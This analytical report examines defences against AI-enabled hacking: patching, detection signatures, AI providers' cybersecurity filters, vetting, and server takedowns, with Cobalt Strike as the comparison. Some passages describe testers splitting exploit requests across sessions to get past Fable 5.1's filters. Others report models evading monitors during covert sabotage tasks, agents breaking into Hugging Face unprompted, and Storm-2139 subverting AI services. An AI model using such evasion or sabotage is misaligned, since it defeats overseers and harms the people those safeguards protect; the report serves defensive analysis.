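Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check the model's findings before it reports them. By November they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94 per cent as real bugs. That percentage includes bugs that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer doesn't consider worth fixing, so it overstates how many of the reports are useful.

Because checking was so slow, Anthropic began to send unchecked findings to maintainers who agreed to receive them. OSS Scanner, the free service it launched in October, does this regularly. Penetration testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version. They judged 85 fit to report, found that 11 were real but duplicates, and rejected one (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*).

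Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, had a much worse experience. Of the 34 reports he had published by early November, 19 described no vulnerability, six were of low severity and nine were still undecided. Curl has had years of close scrutiny, so it may have fewer serious flaws left to find. A maintainer also knows which uses of the program are realistic, and an outside tester may not. OpenSSL's Anton Arapov was happier with the reports his project received, especially those with a working exploit, because an engineer could confirm those straight away.

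Each false report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a patch. As early as May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI scanning project that checks every finding before reporting it, and says maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 findings. He has a stake in the comparison, and his project hasn't shown it can work at Anthropic's scale. But if maintainers' time is the main limit, a developer may get more flaws fixed by sending fewer, better reports, ideally with a tested patch.

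### How much protection a head start gives

Since someone with a model can replace a patched exploit with a new one, defenders who get the model first have to deal with all the flaws an attacker could find with it. The protection they gain depends on three shares:

share protected = share found × share patched × share installed

Suppose defenders find 80 per cent of the flaws an attacker would find, software makers patch half of those, and two-thirds of machines install each patch. On average, a machine is then protected against only 27 per cent of the flaws. That figure would rise to 33 per cent if defenders found every flaw, or to 53 per cent if software makers instead patched everything defenders found.

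Language models have mainly helped with finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that their scores on one test of this skill rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026. Organisations are still slow to install patches. Moody's, the credit rating agency, found in October 2026 that they typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are exploiting.

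Even very good patching leaves openings. If defenders have protected a machine against 90 per cent of the flaws, an attacker who finds ten flaws at random still has a 65 per cent chance that at least one works. Patching still makes the attacker work harder, because most of the flaws they find are useless. Measures that work whatever the flaw, such as the firewalls that would have stopped WannaCry, are therefore more valuable against a model that can find many flaws than against a single stolen exploit.

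Patches also help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program can reveal the flaw. In Anthropic's Chrome test, Mythos Preview wrote working attacks on about half of the patched flaws. In 2017 most attackers had to wait for the Shadow Brokers to publish an exploit, which gave defenders 31 days to install the patch. An attacker with a strong model might need only a day or so after the patch to write an exploit.

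Defenders lose some of their head start while flaws wait in a queue. Ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people find and report the same flaws during the wait. Some of these duplicates may just repeat Anthropic's own findings. But VulnCheck had already noticed in June that maintainers had patched several flaws before Anthropic reported them, in one case with a fix from the security firm AISLE. If other defenders can find these flaws independently, attackers probably can too.

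The queue of flaws that Anthropic hasn't reported to maintainers is also worth stealing. In November it held almost 33,000 possible flaws, including about 4,100 that Anthropic's outside firms had confirmed, though others had already reported some of those. Unlike the NSA, Anthropic wants these flaws fixed, but a thief could use its list just as they could use the NSA's. The public ledger shows only a code for each unreported flaw, and the code reveals nothing about the flaw. Anthropic needs to protect the details behind those codes as carefully as the model's weights.

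If someone stole the weights, the developer couldn't publish a complete set of countermeasures as FireEye did, because it wouldn't know which flaws the thief would find. It could warn vendors of every flaw already on its list and run the model at full speed on the most important software. But maintainers who are months behind on 5,000 reports couldn't handle 33,000 more in a week, so most of the useful work has to happen before the theft.

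## Detecting the tool in use

Patches do little against a command-and-control framework, so defenders have to recognise it on their own machines. They can recognise a tool like Cobalt Strike because every copy of a release shares most of its code. An AI model writes new code for each request, so the company that hosts the model has to do much of the detection.

### Patterns in files, memory and server replies

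A detection signature lists features of a known tool, such as a sequence of bytes or a piece of text, and states which combination of them counts as a match. Many analysts write signatures in YARA, a format that lets different security products use the same signature.

A good signature almost never matches by accident. In random data, a specific sequence of eight bytes has one chance in 256^8, or about 18 billion billion, of appearing at any one position. A scan of a terabyte of random data would have about one chance in 18 million of a false match. Real files aren't random, and unrelated programs often share code, so analysts look for bytes that occur only in the tool and usually require several patterns to match.

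Security software can stop a tool before it starts by checking its file, but products such as Shellter disguise the file. A processor can't run disguised code, so the tool has to return to its original form in memory, where a scanner can search for the patterns it would have looked for in the file. Memory changes constantly and scanning it slows the machine down, so security software can't check all of it all the time.

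Defenders can also look for the attacker's server. A framework's control server often answers connections in a recognizable way, such as with unusual encryption settings or an error page that ordinary web servers don't send. A security company can send the same request to millions of internet addresses and list the servers whose replies match. This can reveal a server before anyone uses it in an attack. But a red team's server gives the same reply as a criminal's, so defenders can identify the software this way but not who is running it.

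### Google's rules for Cobalt Strike

In November 2022 Google released 165 YARA rules for detecting Cobalt Strike. Its researchers had collected the program's main files from version 1.44, released around 2012, to version 4.7, then the latest, according to *Google Makes Cobalt Strike Harder To Abuse* (Enterprise Security Tech, 2022). They catalogued the beacons that run on victims' machines, the small programs that fetch those beacons, and the templates Cobalt Strike uses to build them. *Google provides rules to detect tens of cracked versions of Cobalt Strike* (Paganini, 2022) reports that they had found 34 hacked releases in circulation.

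Google's YARA rules for detecting Cobalt Strike cover every version except the current one. IT World Canada's *YARA rules released to detect threat actors’ use of Cobalt Strike* explains that each release usually has its own beacon component, so a rule can match one version without matching the next. Since cracked copies were typically at least one release behind, Google could target most criminals without affecting customers who kept their software up to date. Greg Sinclair, the Google engineer who led the work, wanted "to move the tool back to the domain of legitimate red teams".

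This approach treats the age of a copy as a sign of who is using it, so the rules will flag a red team that hasn't updated and miss a criminal with a genuine current copy, like the one the Conti gang reportedly bought. Somebody also has to write new rules whenever a release becomes outdated.

Google published the rules on GitHub and on VirusTotal, the file-scanning service it owns. VirusTotal's *Stopping Cobalt Strike with YARA* (2022) presents them as a contribution the whole security community could use. Products from Cisco, ESET, Kaspersky and many other companies could load the rules, so a small organisation could benefit without having its own analysts.

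### Whether attackers moved to quieter tools

It is hard to tell how much the rules improved detection. Many products could already recognise Cobalt Strike, and Cisco had published its own signatures in 2020. A rise in detections after November 2022 could also mean that criminals were using Cobalt Strike more. A good test would run the same cracked copies through security products before and after they adopted the rules, but no one seems to have published one.

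Some attackers had changed tools before the rules came out, so the rules can't have caused those moves. Help Net Security's *Google seeks to make Cobalt Strike useless to attackers* noted at the time that some had switched to Brute Ratel and a framework called DeimosC2, though Cobalt Strike remained very popular. Dark Reading reported that others were replacing Cobalt Strike with Sliver, and that Google had released signatures for Sliver earlier the same month.

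Criminals did not rush to Brute Ratel after Google's release, even though a cracked copy had been circulating since September 2022. By March 2023, four months after the release, Gallagher had counted fewer than 20 Brute Ratel detections, compared with thousands for Cobalt Strike. Ransomware affiliates were still using Cobalt Strike in 2026. Signatures may have had more influence on which new tools became popular. Unit 42 thought AdaptixC2 appealed to attackers partly because few defenders knew it.

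As with FireEye's countermeasures, attackers can read Google's rules and learn what to change. A private signature reveals less, but it doesn't stay secret for long, because a criminal can buy the security product and see which files it blocks. Publishing the rules also makes little difference to Google's main targets, people who download a cracked copy and can't alter it.

The balance is different for the filters that guard AI models. In 2025 OpenAI released the weights of some of its safety classifiers, which are programs that sort requests into safe and unsafe. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, told Fortune (2025) that this would make it easier to develop ways around them and similar safeguards. An attacker who has the classifier can practise on it without sending the developer any suspicious requests. If the classifier stays private, the developer can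 count failed attempts and close the attacker's account, which a maker of antivirus software usually can't do.

### Code without a fixed pattern

A signature for Cobalt Strike works because thousands of attackers use the same beacon. If two people ask a model for a program that steals files, or one person asks twice, the results will probably differ in structure, names and wording, so a signature for one may never match another.

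Defenders can still detect some AI-assisted attacks. Ransomware has to encrypt files no matter who wrote it, so security software can watch for that behaviour. An AI agent may also download Cobalt Strike or Sliver, and existing signatures for those tools will still match. But many harmful actions, such as logging in with a stolen password, look normal on the victim's network.

The developer of a hosted model receives each request, often with an explanation of what the user wants, and can see the answer before the user does. It also knows which account sent the request and what else that account has been used for. It can therefore stop the model from writing an exploit, whereas antivirus software can't act until the file arrives.

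Authorised testers are hard to tell apart from criminals because they ask for the same things. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, and this is how it says Fable 5 should treat them.

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, hiding from defenders | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known users |
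| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, patching, investigating a break-in | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic blocks much of the third category on purpose, as what it calls a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so that a disguised harmful request is more likely to fail. The blocks narrowed in September with Fable 5.1, which lets users search for flaws in source code. Searches in compiled programs are still blocked, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source.

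### How the filters work

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a two-stage check for cybersecurity use. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags anything that appears related to cybersecurity. A second AI model then reads the flagged exchange, and the two results together determine whether the request is blocked. On most of Anthropic's services, a blocked request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8, so the user still gets some help.

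Anthropic trained the second model on examples of harmful exchanges, disguised versions of those exchanges, and attacks that its automated testers had generated. It gave more weight to long tasks in which a model uses tools, since these make large-scale abuse possible.

OpenAI similarly trains its models to refuse harmful requests, runs separate classifiers around them, and checks past activity for abuse. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity. Account history can also change what a user is allowed to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

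OpenAI also monitors every session in which Astra uses tools for signs that the model itself is misbehaving. This matters because no malicious user was directing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Monitors of this kind also miss some misbehaviour. On a test called LinuxArena, Mythos 5.1 completed covert side tasks without a monitoring model noticing in 22 per cent of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9 per cent with it. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

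### What the published error rates measure

A filter can miss a malicious request or block a legitimate one. Developers publish figures on both errors, but few of those figures show how often the filter is wrong in ordinary use.

Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 in June that its safeguards triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, this figure includes correct blocks, so it sets an upper limit on total disruption but isn't a false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate could still be close to it. If 5 per cent of sessions triggered a block and only 0.1 per cent were malicious, at most one block in 50 would have stopped a malicious user.

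Security researchers noticed the disruption immediately. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, found that asking for "secure code" triggered the safeguards. Both requests belong in Anthropic's benign category.

After the June export order, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique that Amazon had reported. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier stopped the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. Its success against one known technique is weak evidence of how well it would stop a new one. By September, Fable 5.1 raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than the less capable Opus 5.

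According to the system card, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in a test covering 16 sensitive subjects, run through Anthropic's programming interface. But Anthropic ran this test without the filters that surround the model in normal use, so the result shows only that the model itself rarely refuses such requests. The filters may still block a security team's requests.

Outside testers provide some of the best evidence on missed attacks. The security firm Gray Swan had an automated attacker try to get useful answers from Fable 5.1 to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker succeeded on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Because the test included only 100 harmful questions, the true success rate on similar ones could be as high as about 3 per cent, and another attacker might do better.

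### One million requests

Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when malicious requests are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer receives a million requests and 0.1 per cent of them are malicious. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would then flag 950 malicious requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

- Malicious requests: 1,000, of which the classifier catches 950 and misses 50.
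- Legitimate requests: 999,000, of which it wrongly flags 9,990.
- Total alarms: 950 + 9,990 = 10,940.

share of alarms that are right = 950 ÷ 10,940 ≈ 8.7 per cent

More than nine in ten alarms are false. Reviewing the alarms from a million requests at ten minutes each would take one person about 1,820 hours, or 46 working weeks, and a large developer receives far more requests than that. Automatically blocking every flagged request would avoid this work, but it would also block 9,990 legitimate users.

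False alarms are more disruptive in long tasks. If an agent sends 100 requests during a job, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, it has a 63 per cent chance of being interrupted at least once. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in certain kinds of work, so many jobs would finish without interruption while incident responders would be blocked repeatedly. Hugging Face had this problem when Anthropic's filters blocked its investigation of the July break-in.

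A second stage reduces false alarms considerably. Suppose a larger classifier reads only the 10,940 flagged requests, confirming 95 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly confirming 5 per cent of the others. About 1,400 alarms remain, and 64 per cent of them are right. The developer pays to run the larger model on only about 1 per cent of its traffic, but misses about 98 malicious requests instead of 50. The gain would be smaller if the same requests confused both classifiers, as is likely when a tester's request looks like a criminal's.

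### How vetting changes the numbers

Most false alarms affect people who do security work. Suppose security teams sent 20,000 of the million requests, all legitimate, and the classifier wrongly flagged 40 per cent of them. Those requests would account for 8,000 of the 9,990 false alarms. The developer could vet these teams and give them a separate service with a filter that flags only 1 per cent of their requests.

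| Group | Requests | Right alarms | False alarms | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 1,000,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Public, without the security teams | 980,000 | 950 | 1,990 | 32.3% |
| Vetted teams, original filter | 20,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 0% |
| Vetted teams, relaxed filter | 20,000 | 0 | 200 | 0% |

Total false alarms fall from 9,990 to 2,190, and the developer catches as many malicious requests as before. An alarm about a member of the public is also more likely to be correct, because fewer people with a good reason to ask for an exploit remain in that group. The developer could therefore make the public filter stricter.

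The third row shows that vetting alone wouldn't have helped the security teams. They benefit only when the developer also relaxes the filter for them, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's access programmes do. A freelance tester who can't join one of these programmes stays in the public group and keeps getting blocked.

The example assumes that no malicious user passes the vetting. A gang that passed, as former Conti members reportedly did with Brute Ratel, would face only the relaxed filter, and so would anyone who stole an approved team's login. Developers therefore have reason to monitor vetted accounts more closely even as they block them less. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5-Cyber, requiring users to accept stricter verification and monitoring, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

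### Linking requests across sessions

A filter that checks each request separately can miss an attack made of harmless-looking parts. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours, trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws. It never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, though, its testers split the work into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as asking for a fix, a test for that fix or an explanation of a type of flaw, without revealing the target or goal.

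In four of the ten sessions, testers produced a working exploit with help from a second, weaker model. In one of these, they used new conversations to get separate components from Fable 5.1, and the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack. Anthropic expects weaker models to do about as well without Fable, so Fable's help may not have given an attacker much. But the session shows that a filter that checks one conversation at a time can miss an attack built across several.

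Combining weak signs can reveal much more. Suppose again that 0.1 per cent of users are malicious, and that a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from a malicious user as from a legitimate one. After one such request, the chance that the sender is malicious is only 0.2 per cent. If ten requests of this kind come from the same user and each is independent evidence, the odds double ten times:

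odds = (1 ÷ 999) × 2^10 = 1,024 ÷ 999, or a chance of about 51 per cent

The requests in a real project are related, so ten of them provide less evidence than this. An authorised penetration test would also look suspicious throughout. The developer can attempt such a calculation only if it keeps the earlier requests, or at least a record of their contents, and can tell that they belong together.

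Anthropic says it keeps data from Fable 5 and later models of this class for 30 days to help detect misuse. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. Some of the attempted misuse Anthropic had seen involved stolen business logins, which are hard to detect without a record of how the real owner normally behaves.

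### Customers who keep their own data

Banks, law firms and hospitals often want zero data retention, under which the developer discards requests and answers once it has processed them. Filters still check each exchange as it happens. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for these customers judge each interaction separately, so they can't connect the parts of an attack split across several. The developer also can't search old requests when it learns of a new kind of misuse.

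Both companies have designed a compromise in which the customer holds the data, or the keys to it, and automated systems look for patterns, but the two designs differ in who learns the result.

| | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data can stay | The customer's own cloud account | The customer's systems, or OpenAI's with the customer's keys |
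| Who receives an alert | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI sees its type and severity |
| Who investigates | The customer's staff | The customer, who can choose to share details with OpenAI |

Anthropic's arrangement works well against a stolen login or a dishonest employee, because the customer wants to catch both and knows its own staff. It works much less well if the customer is the attacker, since a front company would ignore the alert. OpenAI can act against the account, but because it receives only a type and a severity, it will find it harder to tell criminal use from the many false alarms.

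The customer also has to handle those false alarms. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that regulated firms must now staff the alert queue themselves. A large bank can probably do this, but a small hospital may leave the alerts unread.

Anthropic planned to make its system broadly available in autumn 2026, but it was not yet available when the company released Mythos 5.2 in November. Until the system is available, eligible members of Anthropic's cyber programme who already had zero data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2. Some vetted users can therefore work without a stored record that would link one session to the next. OpenAI's approval for Trusted Access does not by itself grant zero data retention.

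If the weights are outside the developer's control, whoever runs the model can leave out the probe and the classifier, and the developer has no account to review. Victims then have to detect the attack on their own networks, from its behaviour or from any familiar tools it uses. Victims of a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike have to do the same, but they can search for a beacon common to its copies.

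## Taking down escaped copies and measuring the effect

Security software can remove a beacon from one victim's machine, but the attacker's server can keep controlling other machines until somebody takes it offline. Since 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and police in several countries have been taking down servers that run cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. In March 2025 Fortra said it was seeing 80 per cent fewer unauthorised copies than two years earlier. Outside counts of Cobalt Strike servers don't show a fall of that size over the same period.

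### The 2023 lawsuit

Fortra sued together with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, which hospitals and other health organisations use to share warnings about attacks. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* links the ransomware families that criminals deploy with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. SecurityWeek reports that the complaint listed 16 unidentified defendants, including members of the Conti, BlackCat and LockBit ransomware groups and brokers who sell access to hacked networks.

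A federal court in New York issued an order on 31 March 2023, and the companies announced it on 6 April. Their case relied on copyright. Running a cracked copy infringes Fortra's copyright whatever the user does with it, so the companies probably did not have to tie each server to a particular break-in. Microsoft made a similar claim about its own code. According to the order, quoted in *Operation Morpheus took down 593 Cobalt Strike servers used by threat actors* (Paganini, 2024), the malware abused Microsoft's "copyrighted declaring code", the lines that tell a program how to call functions built into Windows.

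The action covered only cracked copies, so it left out criminals who had bought a genuine licence, as the Conti gang reportedly did. The maker of a free framework such as Sliver would struggle to bring a similar case, because its licence lets anyone run the program.

The companies can cut off a server by seizing its domain name, the web address that beacons use to find it, and pointing that address at a machine of their own. They can also ask the firm that hosts the server to disconnect it. In both cases, the beacons stay on the victims' machines but no longer receive commands.

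Hosting firms in the United States had to obey the court's order. Elsewhere, Microsoft and Fortra relied on hosting firms to cooperate, and sent notices to those in Latin America and the European Union. According to Axios' *Microsoft and cybersecurity firm Fortra go after top hacking tool* (2023), the order also let the two companies take down servers that criminals set up later.

Microsoft expected criminals to rebuild. Amy Hogan-Burney, who ran its Digital Crimes Unit, called the strategy "advanced persistent disruption" and planned to seek a permanent injunction, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft Fortra get court order to disrupt Cobalt Strike*. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a 2026 summary of its cases, describes two programmes, one automated and one court-monitored, that still find and disrupt new servers.

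### Operation Morpheus

Police joined in with a week of action that began on 24 June 2024. Britain's National Crime Agency led the operation, with forces from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and the United States. They targeted copies of Cobalt Strike at 690 addresses, spread across 129 internet providers in 27 countries. Police took down some servers themselves, and they and security companies notified providers about others. By the end of the week, 593 addresses (86 per cent) were offline.

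Preparation had taken more than two and a half years. Security companies gave the police over 730 reports containing almost 1.2 million indicators, technical traces such as the addresses of suspicious servers. Paganini adds that Europol, the European Union's police agency, organised over 40 meetings to coordinate the work.

The 86 per cent is a share of the servers on the investigators' list, which was far from complete. Bridewell, a British security company, counted more than 6,000 Cobalt Strike servers in 2024, so the 690 on the list were at most 11.5 per cent of its total. Their share of the criminal servers was higher, because Bridewell's total includes servers run by licensed red teams.

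Paul Foster, a director at the National Crime Agency, said such operations work by removing criminals' tools and services. But the police mostly removed rented servers, and a criminal who still had the cracked program could install it on a new one the same day.

### Fortra's 80 per cent

Fortra published its results shortly before the second anniversary of the lawsuit. Besides the 80 per cent fall, it reported that the partners had seized more than 200 domains. The average time between detecting a server and taking it down was less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra has automated part of the process. It keeps sending notices until a host removes the copy, then checks whether the copy comes back.

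Fortra is well placed to count cracked copies because it can use its licence records to tell them from genuine ones. But in its post, Fortra doesn't give the number of copies it saw in 2023 or 2025, or explain how it counted them. An 80 per cent fall could be a drop from 5,000 copies to 1,000 or from 50 to 10. Fortra also has a commercial interest in showing that criminals have trouble using its product.

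The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports a fall in the number of copies, but its headline calls this a fall in malicious use. One copy might control a single laptop or an entire hospital network, so malicious use could have fallen by much more or much less than the number of copies. Fortra also says that criminals now abuse the tool far less often, but it gives no separate evidence for this.

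### Outside counts of Cobalt Strike servers

The best evidence on the first takedown is a daily count of Cobalt Strike servers in Recorded Future's *2023 Adversary Infrastructure Report* (2024). The number dropped noticeably after the court order but was back in its original range "within a few weeks". Recorded Future's explanation is that the takedown covered only servers named in the order, so criminals could set up new ones. This conflicts with Axios' account of the order. Even if the companies had the power to act against later servers, they were evidently not yet using it fast enough to keep the number down.

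The same report describes a more thorough takedown, of a network of infected computers called QakBot. In August 2023 the FBI and its partners used the network's control system to disable the malware on every computer in it. QakBot collapsed almost immediately, but its operators were soon spreading other malware, and a new version of QakBot appeared that December. The takedown was possible because one group ran the whole network. Users of cracked Cobalt Strike each run their own servers, so there is no central system to take over.

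Recorded Future's figures for the following years can be compared with those in Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). Each company's figures are shares of all the servers it linked to offensive security tools.

| Measure of Cobalt Strike | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future: share of servers | About two-thirds | Just over half |
| Recorded Future: change in detections from the year before | Up 65% | Slight decline |
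| Bridewell: share of servers | 42% | 38.4% |
| Bridewell: number of servers | Over 6,000 | 3,944 |

Both companies ranked Cobalt Strike first in both years. Bridewell's count fell by at least 34 per cent, but most of the drop came after Fortra announced its results. Another page of Bridewell's report gives the 2025 total as over 6,000 addresses, and if that number is right, the count may not have fallen.

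### Licensed servers and wider tracking

Licensed red teams account for some of the difference between Fortra's figure and the others. Recorded Future's *2022 Adversary Infrastructure Report* (2022) acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how many servers belong to legitimate testers. If cracked copies made up half the total and the number of licensed copies stayed the same, an 80 per cent fall in cracked copies would reduce the total by only 40 per cent.

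This can't explain why the total went up. Suppose Recorded Future had counted 100 servers in 2023, half of them cracked, and the whole fall in cracked servers, from 50 to 10, came before its next count. For the total to rise by 65 per cent, to 165, the licensed servers would have to increase from 50 to 155. Fortra's customers are unlikely to have tripled their use of the product in a year.

Better tracking is a more plausible reason. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) says the company greatly expanded its monitoring that year, and its count of control servers of all kinds doubled. The company's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) warns that comparisons between years are imperfect because it keeps adding new detections. But to turn an actual fall of 40 per cent into an apparent rise of 65 per cent, the company would have had to find 2.75 times as large a share of Cobalt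 Strike servers as before, a large improvement for a tool it had tracked for years.

The trackers' figures also differ widely. In 2025 Recorded Future attributed more than 35 per cent of the control servers for data-stealing malware to a program called Lumma, while Bridewell attributed 0.6 per cent. These figures depend heavily on what each company looks for, so a trend that appears in only one company's data is weak evidence.

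### How faster takedowns affect the count

The two sets of figures may also differ because a server that is online for only a week still counts as one server in a yearly total. The number online at any moment is:

servers online = new servers per day × average days online

Suppose criminals start ten servers a day and each lasts 50 days, so about 500 are online at once. If takedowns reduce the average life to ten days, about 100 are online, 80 per cent fewer. But criminals still start 3,650 servers a year, so a company that counts every server it sees during the year would report no change.

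If criminals replaced every lost server to keep 500 online, they would have to start 50 a day, and the yearly count would rise fivefold. Yearly totals can therefore rise even when takedowns make criminals spend more time and money. Fortra's 80 per cent drop could also mean that copies stay online for less time, rather than that fewer criminals use them, but nobody can check this without knowing whether Fortra counted copies on a given day or over a longer period.

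Shortening a server's life still helps, because a criminal who loses a server in the middle of an attack may lose control of the victim's machines unless a spare server is ready. But Fortra measures that life from when somebody detects the server, so one that runs unnoticed for a month and goes offline three days after detection counts as a three-day takedown.

### Where the servers are

If takedowns caused the fall in Bridewell's count, the fall should be steepest where hosting firms have to comply. China hosted about 45 per cent of the Cobalt Strike servers in 2024 and 42.3 per cent in 2025, while the US share rose from 17 to 18.9 per cent. The following estimates are based on these shares and an assumed total of 6,000 servers for 2024.

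| Country | 2024 | 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,700 | 1,668 | 38% |
| United States | 1,020 | 745 | 27% |

The number fell faster in China, where an American court order has no force and whose police didn't take part in Operation Morpheus. This may be partly because more of the American servers belong to licensed testers, whom the takedowns don't target. Chinese hosting firms may also have acted voluntarily on Fortra's notices. Even so, the pattern suggests that something besides takedowns caused much of the fall, such as attackers hiding their servers better or a change in Bridewell's tracking.

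It also shows that the campaign has to reach China and Hong Kong, which together hosted 58 per cent of the servers in 2025. Three Chinese cloud companies alone hosted 37 per cent. Seizing domain names can help, since a server in China may use a domain whose registry is in the United States, but it doesn't work when the attacker gives the beacon an IP address instead.

### Share, number and displacement

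A tool's share of detected servers can fall much more than its number of servers if the tracker starts detecting more tools. Suppose a tracker finds 3,000 servers one year, 2,000 of them running Cobalt Strike. The next year it can detect more tools and finds 3,700 servers, 1,900 of them running Cobalt Strike. Cobalt Strike's share drops from 67 to 51 per cent, but its number of servers drops by only 5 per cent. Recorded Future gives roughly this explanation for its own figures in 2025.

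Shares can also exaggerate displacement. In Bridewell's data, Sliver gained about 130 servers, rising from about 2,250 to 2,381, while Cobalt Strike lost over 2,000. Sliver's share of offensive tools rose from about 15 to 23.2 per cent, mainly because the total fell from more than 15,000 servers to 10,272. Brute Ratel, another obvious alternative to Cobalt Strike, fell from about 600 servers to 315.

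Recorded Future saw Sliver and Brute Ratel rise significantly in 2024, and thinks pressure on Cobalt Strike was probably one reason. But Sliver is free, and criminals already had a cracked copy of Brute Ratel, so both might have grown without the takedowns. AdaptixC2 was still a small part of Bridewell's count in 2025, although by October it had overtaken Brute Ratel.

The evidence for displacement is stronger in the market for data-stealing malware. After police acted against one program, RedLine, another, Lumma, grew to dominate the market. When Microsoft and its partners seized about 2,300 of Lumma's domains in May 2025, Lumma survived but lost part of its business to a competitor called Vidar. Bridewell describes the pattern as programs replacing one another rather than being eradicated.

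### Data that would show less harm

A server count can't show whether fewer people became victims. Suppose ransomware gangs carry out 100 attacks a month, 50 of them with cracked Cobalt Strike, and takedowns then cut those 50 to ten, a fall of 80 per cent. If most of the gangs that used it switch tools, and attacks with other tools rise from 50 to 85, the total is still 95 and the harm has fallen by only 5 per cent.

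Companies that investigate break-ins could supply the missing numbers. They would have to report how many attacks they handled each month, how many involved a cracked copy, and what the attackers used in the others. Microsoft's figure of 68 attacks on healthcare organisations could have been a starting point, but Fortra's post on the results gives no matching figure for the two years that followed. Microsoft's figure also covers attacks by whole ransomware families and doesn't show that a cracked copy played a part in each one.

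Recorded Future already identifies victims by watching which organisations' computers contact known control servers. In 2025, Cobalt Strike, its variants and Sliver accounted for about 67 per cent of the victim events the company linked to offensive tools. It could compare the number of victims before and after each takedown, but it would need a way to exclude authorised tests.

Investigators could also estimate the effect of Operation Morpheus by checking whether the 593 servers that went offline gained fewer new victims over the next month than the 97 that stayed up. The comparison would be imperfect because the most determined criminals may choose hosts that ignore complaints. Fortra could provide better evidence by publishing monthly counts of unauthorised copies, starting before the lawsuit and using the same detection rules throughout.

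### Storm-2139 and stolen access to AI

Microsoft has used similar legal methods against a group it calls Storm-2139, which sold access to AI models. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members used customers' login credentials exposed in public sources to get into AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They altered what the services would do, then resold the access with instructions for producing banned content. The content buyers made included sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

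The group divided the work much as sellers of cracked software do. Some members wrote the tools, others adapted and sold them at various prices, and customers produced the images. Someone who wrote to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one of the group's relay servers had over 3,500 users, but may have wanted to shift blame onto a rival.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court. A judge let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the network's operation, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). When the court unsealed the case in January, members of the network speculated about who the defendants were and began to blame one another. Some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and several suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame others.

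In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but kept their names secret to protect possible criminal investigations, and was preparing to refer the case to police in several countries. In its 2026 summary, Microsoft credits the seizures with cutting off Storm-2139's income. The summary mentions arrests or prison sentences in two other cases, but none in this one.

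Microsoft does not say in either of its accounts how much the misuse fell. It could measure this far more easily than Fortra can, because every request made with a stolen credential goes through its own machines. It could count those requests before and after the seizure and see whether the same users returned with other credentials.

Microsoft could cancel the stolen credentials, and search public websites for others that customers had exposed by mistake, without going to court. The lawsuit was useful for things outside Microsoft's control, such as acting against the group's shop and identifying its members. Without the lawsuit, the group could have kept replacing cancelled credentials with newly stolen ones.

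### Weights that someone runs privately

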